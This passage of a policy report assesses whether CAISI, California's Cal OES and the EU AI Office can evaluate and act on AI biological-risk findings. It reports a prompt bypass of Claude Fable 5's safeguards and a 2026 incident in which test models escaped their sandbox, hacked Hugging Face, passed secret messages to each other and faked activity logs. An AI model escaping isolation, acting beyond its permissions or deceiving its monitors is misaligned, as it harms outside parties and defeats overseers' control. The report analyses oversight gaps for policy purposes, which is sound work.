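The government chose chemistry as the subject, and its evaluators now have questions that developers cannot have trained their models on. This helps because a model can score well on a familiar test without being more capable. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model, but DualChem only measures how accurately models answer questions. Accuracy scores cannot show how much a novice would gain, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found for biology. The benchmark also took 20 months to appear, and developers released several generations of models in that time.

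In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication continue where possible and praised the center's work on security flaws in Chinese models from DeepSeek (Budd, 2026). In July the center and its British counterpart still published an assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. By November, however, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

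There is good reason to keep some biological results secret, since a detailed account of what a model does with its safeguards removed might help an attacker. But CAISI could publish how many models it tested on biology, what kinds of comparison it used and how often it disagreed with the developer. Without even that information, outsiders cannot tell whether its biologists catch the sort of mistake that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the laboratory trial.

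### Money and leadership

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer says the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money. ABC News says the institute has eight times as much, but counts only the center's $10 million appropriation. Both ratios put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

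NIST does not give the center's headcount. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

The budget limits what CAISI can check for itself. Running two laboratory trials a year, as METR suggested, would cost about $3.8 million. That is 38% of the appropriation, or about a quarter of the center's funding if the loan is included. CAISI also has to test models' hacking abilities, assess Chinese models and help write standards. It could afford an occasional laboratory trial, but regular trials would probably require a larger budget or another agency's money.

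On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew that proposal as well, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's greater benefit might be to prevent an administration from abolishing the center by itself.

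Unstable leadership is a problem for the center. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, calls Fall's departure a resignation in one passage and an ouster in another, citing press reports for both (Khanna, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, and in November the center still had no permanent leader.

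According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, around April Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

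Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. A shorter route to the White House could save days when a biological warning is urgent. But moving three senior people would be a large loss for such a small office. Other agencies may also find it harder to trust a finding that goes through political advisers first.

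### What Commerce can force a developer to do

CAISI can test a model and advise on what it finds, but it cannot make a developer submit a model, delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require vetting and should build a voluntary scheme on CAISI's existing tools.

BIS has much stronger powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It has regularly used these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Biological weapons are weapons of mass destruction, so this would be an obvious power to use if CAISI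 found that a model could help a foreign group make them.

An export license is nevertheless a strange tool for biosecurity, because it controls what foreign nationals can get, wherever they are, while the person misusing a model may be an American at home. The events of June 2026 show that a letter requiring a license can end up blocking everyone's access to a model.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

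On June 2, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It called for a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Other parts of government would design the framework, and Commerce would only be consulted, through NIST. The order did not mention biology, and it stated that it created no mandatory licensing for new models.

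A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. The US government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of them. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality,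 so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. That claim served Anthropic's interests, but it was specific enough for the government's evaluators to check.

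Talks continued for two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Commerce withdrew its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and users regained access on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant bypasses and misuse, and computing power to run its tests.

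### Did Commerce act on a technical finding?

Commerce stopped a model within three days of its release, when hundreds of millions of people could use it. It did this with a letter, which required no new law. An agency would need to act that quickly to stop a model from helping with a biological attack.

It is much less clear that anyone established how serious the finding was before the letter went out. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member of Congress pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce, CAISI. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

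Transformer, by contrast, attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and CAISI seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but those tests appear to have had little influence. Kessler's testimony does not really contradict this account, because Kessler never told the committee that CAISI had recommended the letter.

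The best evidence that technical work affected Commerce's decisions comes from the end of the dispute, when CAISI tested the new safeguards and Commerce lifted the controls. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes had persuaded officials. Commerce showed that it could stop a model and later reverse itself, but not that its specialists had an established role in either decision.

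Neither Anthropic's nor Commerce's public account of the dispute mentions a biological danger. The bypass concerned software flaws, and the new classifier targeted cybersecurity tasks. But Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Fable 5 also had safeguards for biology, which sent certain questions to an older model. Someone could have tried to bypass those safeguards in the same way.

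Anthropic had also given a biological warning by then, saying it believed Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This risk seems at least as worrying as a bypass that produced results other models could match. The government may have examined the warning privately and been satisfied with the safeguards, but if so, it has not said who reached that view or how.

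### The invented finding at Commerce

If the developer in the invented case had an agreement with CAISI and shared its 40-person trial six weeks before release, CAISI's biologists could read the protocol, and its measurement specialists could see that "no significant uplift" was a poor summary of the results. CAISI could also ask for the raw records and run automated tests on a version of the model without safeguards, but it would not have time to repeat the laboratory trial.

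CAISI would then have to persuade someone else to act. The developer might be the easiest to persuade, and could agree to stricter safeguards or limited access for the first few months. If it refused, CAISI would need to take the matter to Lutnick or the White House. The June order would not help directly, since its threshold is based on hacking ability. But a model that is good at biology may well be good at hacking too, so the government might have it for 30 days under the order. CAISI could use that time for biological tests if the NSA and the developer agreed.

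Another letter from Lutnick might not keep the model from novices, the people the trial was about. Some of the developer's American customers could be novices, and an export license requirement does not apply to American citizens at home. The June letter shut everyone out only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest. A developer that checked passports could comply with such a letter and keep selling the model to Americans.

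The letter might not hold up in court either. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress has also been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. A letter based on weapons of mass destruction might be easier to defend than one based on hacking, but the same argument about remote access would apply.

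### How far to rely on CAISI

Despite these problems, CAISI is arguably the strongest recipient in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, and other large developers joined them in May 2026. It has a chemical and biological team and access to classified information, and it is in the same department as BIS. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer reports that people in Washington widely regard CAISI's technical staff as among the best in government.

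*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI lead tests of biological design tools with help from the interagency TRAINS taskforce. It also warns that proposed budget cuts could destroy expertise the government needs. Biological design tools may be too small to fall under SB 53, so a voluntary test by CAISI could be the only time a federal or state government examines one before its release.

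Although both institutes had access to leading models, CAISI has much less finished work to show than the British institute, which has far more money and staff. Transformer observed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, and developers choose what to publish.

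Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, was harsher in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He said the government had done "no hiring of experts" and called its model approval process almost "vibes-based". The hiring claim is overstated, since CAISI had been seeking biologists only months earlier. The criticism of the approval process is hard to dismiss, because the government has kept its decision framework secret and its main testing body had so little say in June.

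The objection that CAISI depends on developers' consent has since become more complicated. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to saying the same when asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, replying that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's process. A developer that refused to let CAISI test a new model would take a considerable risk.

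But this kind of pressure works better for getting access to a model than for getting an honest account of what its developer already knows, because officials can notice a withheld model more easily than a withheld result from a small, ambiguous trial. A developer might once have shared such a result with CAISI to get a second opinion. After June, its lawyers would have to consider whether the secretary could base a letter on it, and no federal law would stop them from advising the company not to share it.

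## Can California's Office of Emergency Services judge these reports and act on them?

A developer can withhold an ambiguous test result from CAISI without breaking federal law. California's SB 53 gives developers less discretion. They must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and large developers must also summarize the risks of using their own models internally. This entitles Cal OES to some information that CAISI can only request. But Cal OES has much less experience with AI models than CAISI, and there is no mention of a biologist in its published plans for SB 53.

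### A portal at the cybersecurity center

Cal OES leads California's response to major emergencies of every kind. It directs local, state and federal resources, organizes mutual aid between regions and secures federal disaster money, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the office for 2026-27, including about $2.4 billion for grants and disaster funding and 533 positions in emergency management.

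SB 53 reports go to a small part of Cal OES, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center in its Homeland Security Division, which runs the portal. The center shares intelligence about cyberattacks and coordinates the response to them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The only other service offered on the Cal OES page that links to the portal is free membership for public bodies in a network for sharing information about cyber threats.

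This is a sensible place to report that someone has stolen a model's weights or that a model has deceived its developer, since the staff know how intruders get into computer systems. A report about a biological attack would arrive through the same portal and probably reach the same people.

The text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack requires Cal OES to review every incident report that a developer submits. Cal OES may also send those reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The statute does not set the same rules for internal-use summaries. Cal OES must set up a way to receive them and protect them from unauthorized access, but the statute does not expressly require anyone to review them. If Cal OES received a finding of novice uplift at all before a model's release, it would most likely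 be in one of these summaries.

Cal OES plans to use the summaries. Jonathan Snow, who runs its Homeland Security Division, told legislators in August 2026 that the summaries would help the center identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit.

### Two positions and a science advisor

For 2026-27, Newsom proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES's work on SB 53. The stated purpose was to set up channels for incident reports and summaries, and the request did not mention evaluating the submissions. In the same package, he proposed three positions and $668,000 a year for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. He also proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53.

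These are the amounts requested, and the final budget may differ. In March 2026 the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving the SB 53 item open. They noted that earlier estimates of the bill's cost had left out Cal OES, an omission the administration blamed on late amendments. The portal was running by August.

Two people may be enough to read everything. If five large developers each filed a summary every quarter, Cal OES would get 20 a year, or fewer than one every two weeks. Incident reports should be rarer still, because most kinds of incident are reportable only if they involve serious harm. The bigger problem is that two people are unlikely to know laboratory biology, trial statistics, machine learning and threat intelligence between them, and the request does not specify which of these skills Cal OES would hire for.

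Since June 2026 the office has had an AI science advisor, Michael Chen, from the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that places scientists in state government. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) lists the job's priorities as critical safety incidents, AI and cyber defense, and the risks of developers' internal use of AI, such as sabotage by AI agents and the automation of AI research.

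Chen previously worked at METR, where he advised leading developers on how to assess and disclose catastrophic risks. He also helped review a developer's report on the risk of sabotage by its AI agents. That review prepared him well to read an internal-use summary, because reviewers learn to notice when a company's conclusion goes further than its evidence. He has also worked with CAISI, so he should know whom to call there.

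The job description does not mention biology. A biological attack could be a critical safety incident, which would make it part of Chen's job, but the two risks of internal use that the announcement names concern AI agents and automated research. Chen is also supposed to work with academic researchers and could ask a university virologist for advice. That would be an informal favor unless Cal OES arranged it in advance, and the virologist would need permission to see a confidential summary.

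The rest of the state's work on SB 53 does not provide a biologist either. The California Department of Technology has its own science advisor and its own item for the law on a California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee agenda, but its task is to advise the legislature on whom the law should cover. When Snow listed the center's partners in August, he named the FBI, the federal Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, regional intelligence centers, operators of critical infrastructure and private security firms, but no health agency. Cal OES may well have good contacts at the state health department from earlier emergencies, but Snow did not describe any role for those contacts in handling AI reports.

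### What an emergency office does well

Cal OES's general disaster experience would matter a great deal in an attack. People would already be ill by the time a developer filed an incident report, and the state would have to get staff, supplies and federal help to the right counties, as Cal OES does in every large disaster. CAISI has no comparable role, and even excellent model evaluators could not do this work.

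The Homeland Security Division also includes the State Threat Assessment Center and works with the regional centers where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. An analyst there might be able to check whether the police already knew of a suspicious user of a model. Threat intelligence is one of the harder skills for an outside scientist to provide, and Cal OES has at least some of it in the same division as the portal.

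Another state law, *Government Code section 11549.65* (Public.Law), requires Cal OES to analyze, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties, and to report to the governor. An analysis of hospitals or water systems could cover biological attacks. But the law is about threats to infrastructure, so an attack that spread from person to person might fall outside it.

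The office's record with complicated technology is less encouraging. It expected to finish a new 911 telephone system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and now expects to finish in 2030. The Senate committee's staff wrote that Cal OES's earlier updates had omitted or understated serious problems. A telephone network is very different from a reporting portal, but legislators have reason to ask for evidence when Cal OES describes how the portal is working.

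### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of SB 53 was a computer security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, including an unreleased prototype, with some safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They found an unknown flaw in the software that isolated them, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material about the test they were taking. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Assembly committee's background paper.

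CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the transcript of an August 10 legislative hearing, includes OpenAI's own account of how this happened. John Lindsay of OpenAI said that agents in separate test environments had improvised a way to pass information to each other through shared software. The company stopped the tests, shut down the prototype and brought in outside investigators. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organizations' systems.

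At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. Snow answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He did not say whether anyone had filed a report. He had already acknowledged that the state knew of the incidents through the companies' voluntary disclosures.

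Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for most of SB 53's categories, because the break-in did not kill or injure anyone and nobody has put the damage near $1 billion. It is harder to defend for the deception category, which does not require harm. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique against a developer's monitoring. The statute excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out, but OpenAI was testing for hacking. The incident would also need to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did.

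Snow did not explain how Cal OES had dealt with this category. At the same hearing, Lindsay said he could not give a definite legal classification until OpenAI had finished investigating. Cal OES had thus reached a view before OpenAI was ready to. It also did so before the fullest outside account, METR's investigation describing the message board, came out later in August. Cal OES might reach the same view with all the facts, but a biological incident could look minor in its first weeks and later prove serious.

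Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53," and that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She thought the companies' voluntary disclosures had probably told California more than the law would. Snow said that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

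That is a fair description of the law, and a state office that received a report of every minor hack would soon stop paying attention to them. But the break-in at Hugging Face was large, and by its own reading of the law, the state had no right to an incident report. The outside investigation could not fill every gap either. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior as early as May. The two groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

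A biological near miss might stay hidden longer than the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim, an outside company, detected on its own systems. If a customer spent weeks getting dangerous biological help from a model and then stopped, only the developer's logs would show it, and SB 53 does not seem to require a report.

Cal OES responded to the summer's events. By August 10, its cybersecurity center had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 and planned more meetings. It was also writing standard procedures for how the state would respond to a report and which agencies would take part. These steps are useful, but the law had been in force since January, so for at least seven months the state could have received a biological report without finished procedures for handling it.

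### What California can make a developer do

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which analyzed SB 53 in 2025, expected the reporting system to ensure that severe events were "tracked and addressed in a timely manner." Cal OES can track events, but it has much less power to address them, at least when that depends on the developer. It can warn other agencies and organize an emergency response, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, finds that the agency "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior". SB 53 does not let it stop a model, delay a release or order stronger safeguards.

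The reporting provisions also do not give Cal OES an express right to ask follow-up questions. The statute does not expressly require a developer to hand over test records or make its scientists available. If the company in the invented case wrote only that its trial had found no statistically significant uplift, Cal OES could ask for the two success rates, but SB 53 would not require the company to provide them.

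The attorney general enforces the law, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). A developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to report a qualifying incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or violates its published safety framework. The legislature lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before it passed the bill, according to a later California Legislature analysis. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies.

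A developer's own framework may be the best basis for a biological case. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives novices significant help with biological weapons unless certain safeguards are in place. If it released such a model without them, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the broken promise, even if the model had not yet harmed anyone. But the attorney general would have to show that the model crossed the company's threshold, which requires the same scientific judgment as interpreting the report. A company can also change its framework if it publishes a justification for any material change.

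The state may not learn about the violation anyway. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against using SB 53 as a national model and so had an interest in making it look weak, but the events of 2026 support its point. Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI had made it public. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

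The lawsuit shows that the state can act when a company does damage, but a lawsuit is a slow remedy. California filed this one four months after the break-in, and a court case would not help much with a dangerous model due for release in six weeks.

SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. It would have required frontier companies to determine whether their products could lead to mass deaths, pay for annual outside audits and maintain a way to shut their models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, although nobody can test that claim now. For biology, the audits might have mattered more than the definition of an incident, because auditors could have examined a company's evidence before anyone was hurt.

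### The proposals of autumn 2026

On September 18, after the break-ins, Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to the law by November 16, including a "kill switch" of the kind he had previously vetoed. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that Newsom also wanted outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their safety frameworks, and a wider duty to report incidents, covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

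The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations, which came out on November 18. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. Companies would need verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

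| Proposal | What would change | Effect on uplift that a developer finds before release |
|---|---|---|
| Wider incident reporting | Developers would report more kinds of incident, including some losses of control | Little, unless the new definition covers test results |
| Independent testing | Outsiders would test models before and after release | Could bring the uplift to light early, if the tests cover biology |
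| Emergency shutdown | The state could order a company to switch off a model | Could stop misuse after release, if officials recognize an emergency |
| Cap on recursive self-improvement | The state could limit the use of AI to build more capable AI | None directly |

Independent testing would help most with biological risk. It could reveal uplift even if the developer had left it out of its internal-use summary, without anyone having to be harmed first. The state could build on SB 813, which Newsom has already signed and which sets up a framework for outside organizations to verify AI systems. Wider incident reporting would help less, because both the order and the recommendations respond mainly to models that escaped their developers' control, and a model that answers a user's dangerous biological question has not escaped control.

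The proposals for emergency shutdowns would give California a power that Cal OES now lacks, but someone would have to decide that an emergency existed. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary from a trade site, points out that the proposals don't define the trigger. The decision might be straightforward during an attack, but it would be much harder if the only evidence were the invented 40-person trial. In June, the Commerce Department made a comparable decision that cut off everyone who used the model, without showing that its technical staff had assessed the danger. California could make the same mistake, or it could wait for certainty that a small trial cannot provide.

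The governor's office named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as outside experts who advised on the recommendations. They have strong backgrounds in technology, law and science policy, and Nelson once led the White House science office. The announcement does not describe any of them as a biologist, and the summary of the recommendations does not propose that Cal OES hire biologists. None of the proposals had become law by late November. The governor-elect intends to work on them with the legislature starting in January 2027.

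### New York and Illinois

Developers will also have to deal with other states, and Snow called the laws in New York and Illinois "very similar" to SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she announced that the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, would house the new oversight office. A financial regulator is used to examining what companies tell it and asking for more, so it might be better than Cal OES at questioning a weak summary. But it has much less experience of disasters and no obvious advantage in biological expertise. The content of the reports may not differ much, since New York's legislators planned to rewrite their law largely to match California's language, according to CalMatters (2025). Similar definitions in Illinois would also leave out most findings from tests. If each state hired its own specialists, the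 states would compete for a small number of people to read nearly the same documents. Sharing one team of reviewers would be cheaper, but the states' confidentiality rules would have to allow it.

### Sorting what arrives

California can improve much of this without a new law, and Cal OES had still not finished its procedures in August. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues lists triage, the first sorting of reports by urgency and by who should handle them, among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Chen worked on that report before he joined Cal OES, so someone at the office has already thought about triage.

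Some biological reports would be easy to sort. If a developer reports that 60 people are seriously ill and that the person responsible appears to have used its model, the cybersecurity center can see that this is urgent without a statistician's help. It should immediately call the FBI and the state health department, give them the developer's contact details, and alert the rest of Cal OES. The office is well suited to this, provided the person watching the portal knows whom to call at night and does not take the 15-day reporting period to mean the report can wait.

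In the other, the fourth paragraph of an internal-use summary mentions that a small study of novices found no statistically significant uplift on biological tasks. An analyst looking for intrusions and stolen weights could easily miss that sentence. A written rule that any summary mentioning a test of biological weapons capability goes to a named biologist and a named statistician within a day would help. They would send the developer a standard set of questions about the number of participants, the success rate in each group, the comparison, the safeguards and the planned release date. Two employees could run this process if the specialists were on call elsewhere.

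The developer might refuse to answer, but a refusal would still be useful to know about six weeks before a release. Cal OES could then ask CAISI whether it had tested the same model. Before sending CAISI the summary, Cal OES would need a lawyer's opinion, because SB 53's express permission to pass documents to the federal government covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, not internal-use summaries. Cal OES should get that opinion now, while it is writing its procedures, rather than during those six weeks.

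## Can the EU AI Office judge these reports and act on them?

Cal OES could ask the developer in the invented case how many novices in each group completed the task, but the developer would not have to answer. Once the model is on the EU market, the EU AI Office can ask the same question, and the European Commission can fine a company that refuses to reply. The office also starts with more evidence than Cal OES, because the model reports it receives from developers that have signed the EU code include test results and sample outputs. It is much less clear who in the office could tell a worrying biological result from a harmless one.

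### The safety unit

Before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the figures in reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the safety unit at 36 people in late July.

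The office has grown quickly. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, wanted more than 200 people in two of the office's units by the end of 2025. By autumn 2025 the whole office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have made at least 160, but Virkkunen's later figure suggests that the office fell short.

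On July 31, 2026, the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that enforcement covers fake photos and sexually explicit material as well as the most dangerous models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that in late September the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit. Most of the 38 had therefore either not arrived or gone to other units.

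The Commission has not published how many staff work on biological risk. If the safety unit divided 40 people evenly among the code's four systemic risks, ten would work on CBRN, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The unit's emphasis on cybersecurity suggests that the real number is lower. The office also has a unit for AI in health and life science, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Some of its staff may well be biologists, but the Commission has not described any role for them in judging weapons risk.

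Hiring more biologists would not be easy. Transformer found that applicants waited months for a decision and sometimes took other jobs in the meantime. Many European specialists prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. The office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay. AI companies offer engineers far more, but these salaries are respectable by academic standards, so the pay may be less of a deterrent to virologists than to machine learning specialists.

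The rule that staff must be EU citizens is probably a bigger obstacle for biology. It excludes most American and British specialists, and much of the published research on AI and biological weapons comes from the US and the UK. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. In 2025, at least two people left the AI Office to work there.

The AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser, who will support the testing of models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Applications were due by December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn.

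### Biology under contract

The office has hired outside organizations to do much of the biological work. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots, for help in assessing AI risks. The office needed contractors to carry out its enforcement tasks, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender for technical assistance. The CBRN lot was worth €1.8 million, according to *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* by SamuelK (2025), a procurement adviser, though the value of the signed contract may differ.

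A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, won the lot. Its other members are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks, and three more organizations work as subcontractors. The announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), promises three years of work:

- workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds;
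- benchmarks for those scenarios, and a standard way of reporting CBRN risks;
- red-team tests of frontier models, including how far they could help people who want to cause harm;
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and safeguards.

The thresholds could be especially useful, because they would settle before a novice trial what size of gain should worry the office.

SecureBio (2026) will adapt existing biological tests, write new ones for threats those tests miss, and measure how human experts score. The existing tests include its Virology Capabilities Test, but leading models have outscored most virologists on it since early 2025, so the new tests matter more. SecureBio also has a contract with CAISI. Sharing a supplier should help the AI Office and CAISI compare results, although a flaw in SecureBio's tests could mislead both.

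The €1.8 million budget provides €600,000 a year for three years, to cover all four kinds of weapon. The tender includes uplift studies on request, but a single laboratory trial like the one METR priced at $1.9 million would use up nearly the whole budget. The office can afford expert readers, automated tests and perhaps a small study of novices at a computer. It would need a new budget to check for itself whether novices can do the laboratory work.

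There is no public record of a finished threshold, benchmark or model assessment from this contract. This is only weak evidence of delay, because the tender specified new tests that would stay private to the Commission. Like CAISI, the Commission could still disclose how many models it has tested for biological risk.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, has published more. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it worked with the AI Office to run a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies. All six help the Commission decide which models count as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, but none is a biological evaluation. One of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), recommends reserving the most expensive tests for highly capable models and those intended for high-risk uses. It also describes a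 "crucial need" for specialists such as biologists in developing and running CBRN tests.

### Sixty advisers

Since June 1, 2026, the AI Office has also had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve for two years. The European Commission's list of their fields includes capability evaluation, misuse, cyber offense and the measurement of computing power, but not biology. Still, the members include Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, both known for their biosecurity work. Members have signed confidentiality declarations, so the office should be able to show them sensitive material. Nelson or Pannu could probably spot the weakness in the invented developer's summary within an hour of seeing the results.

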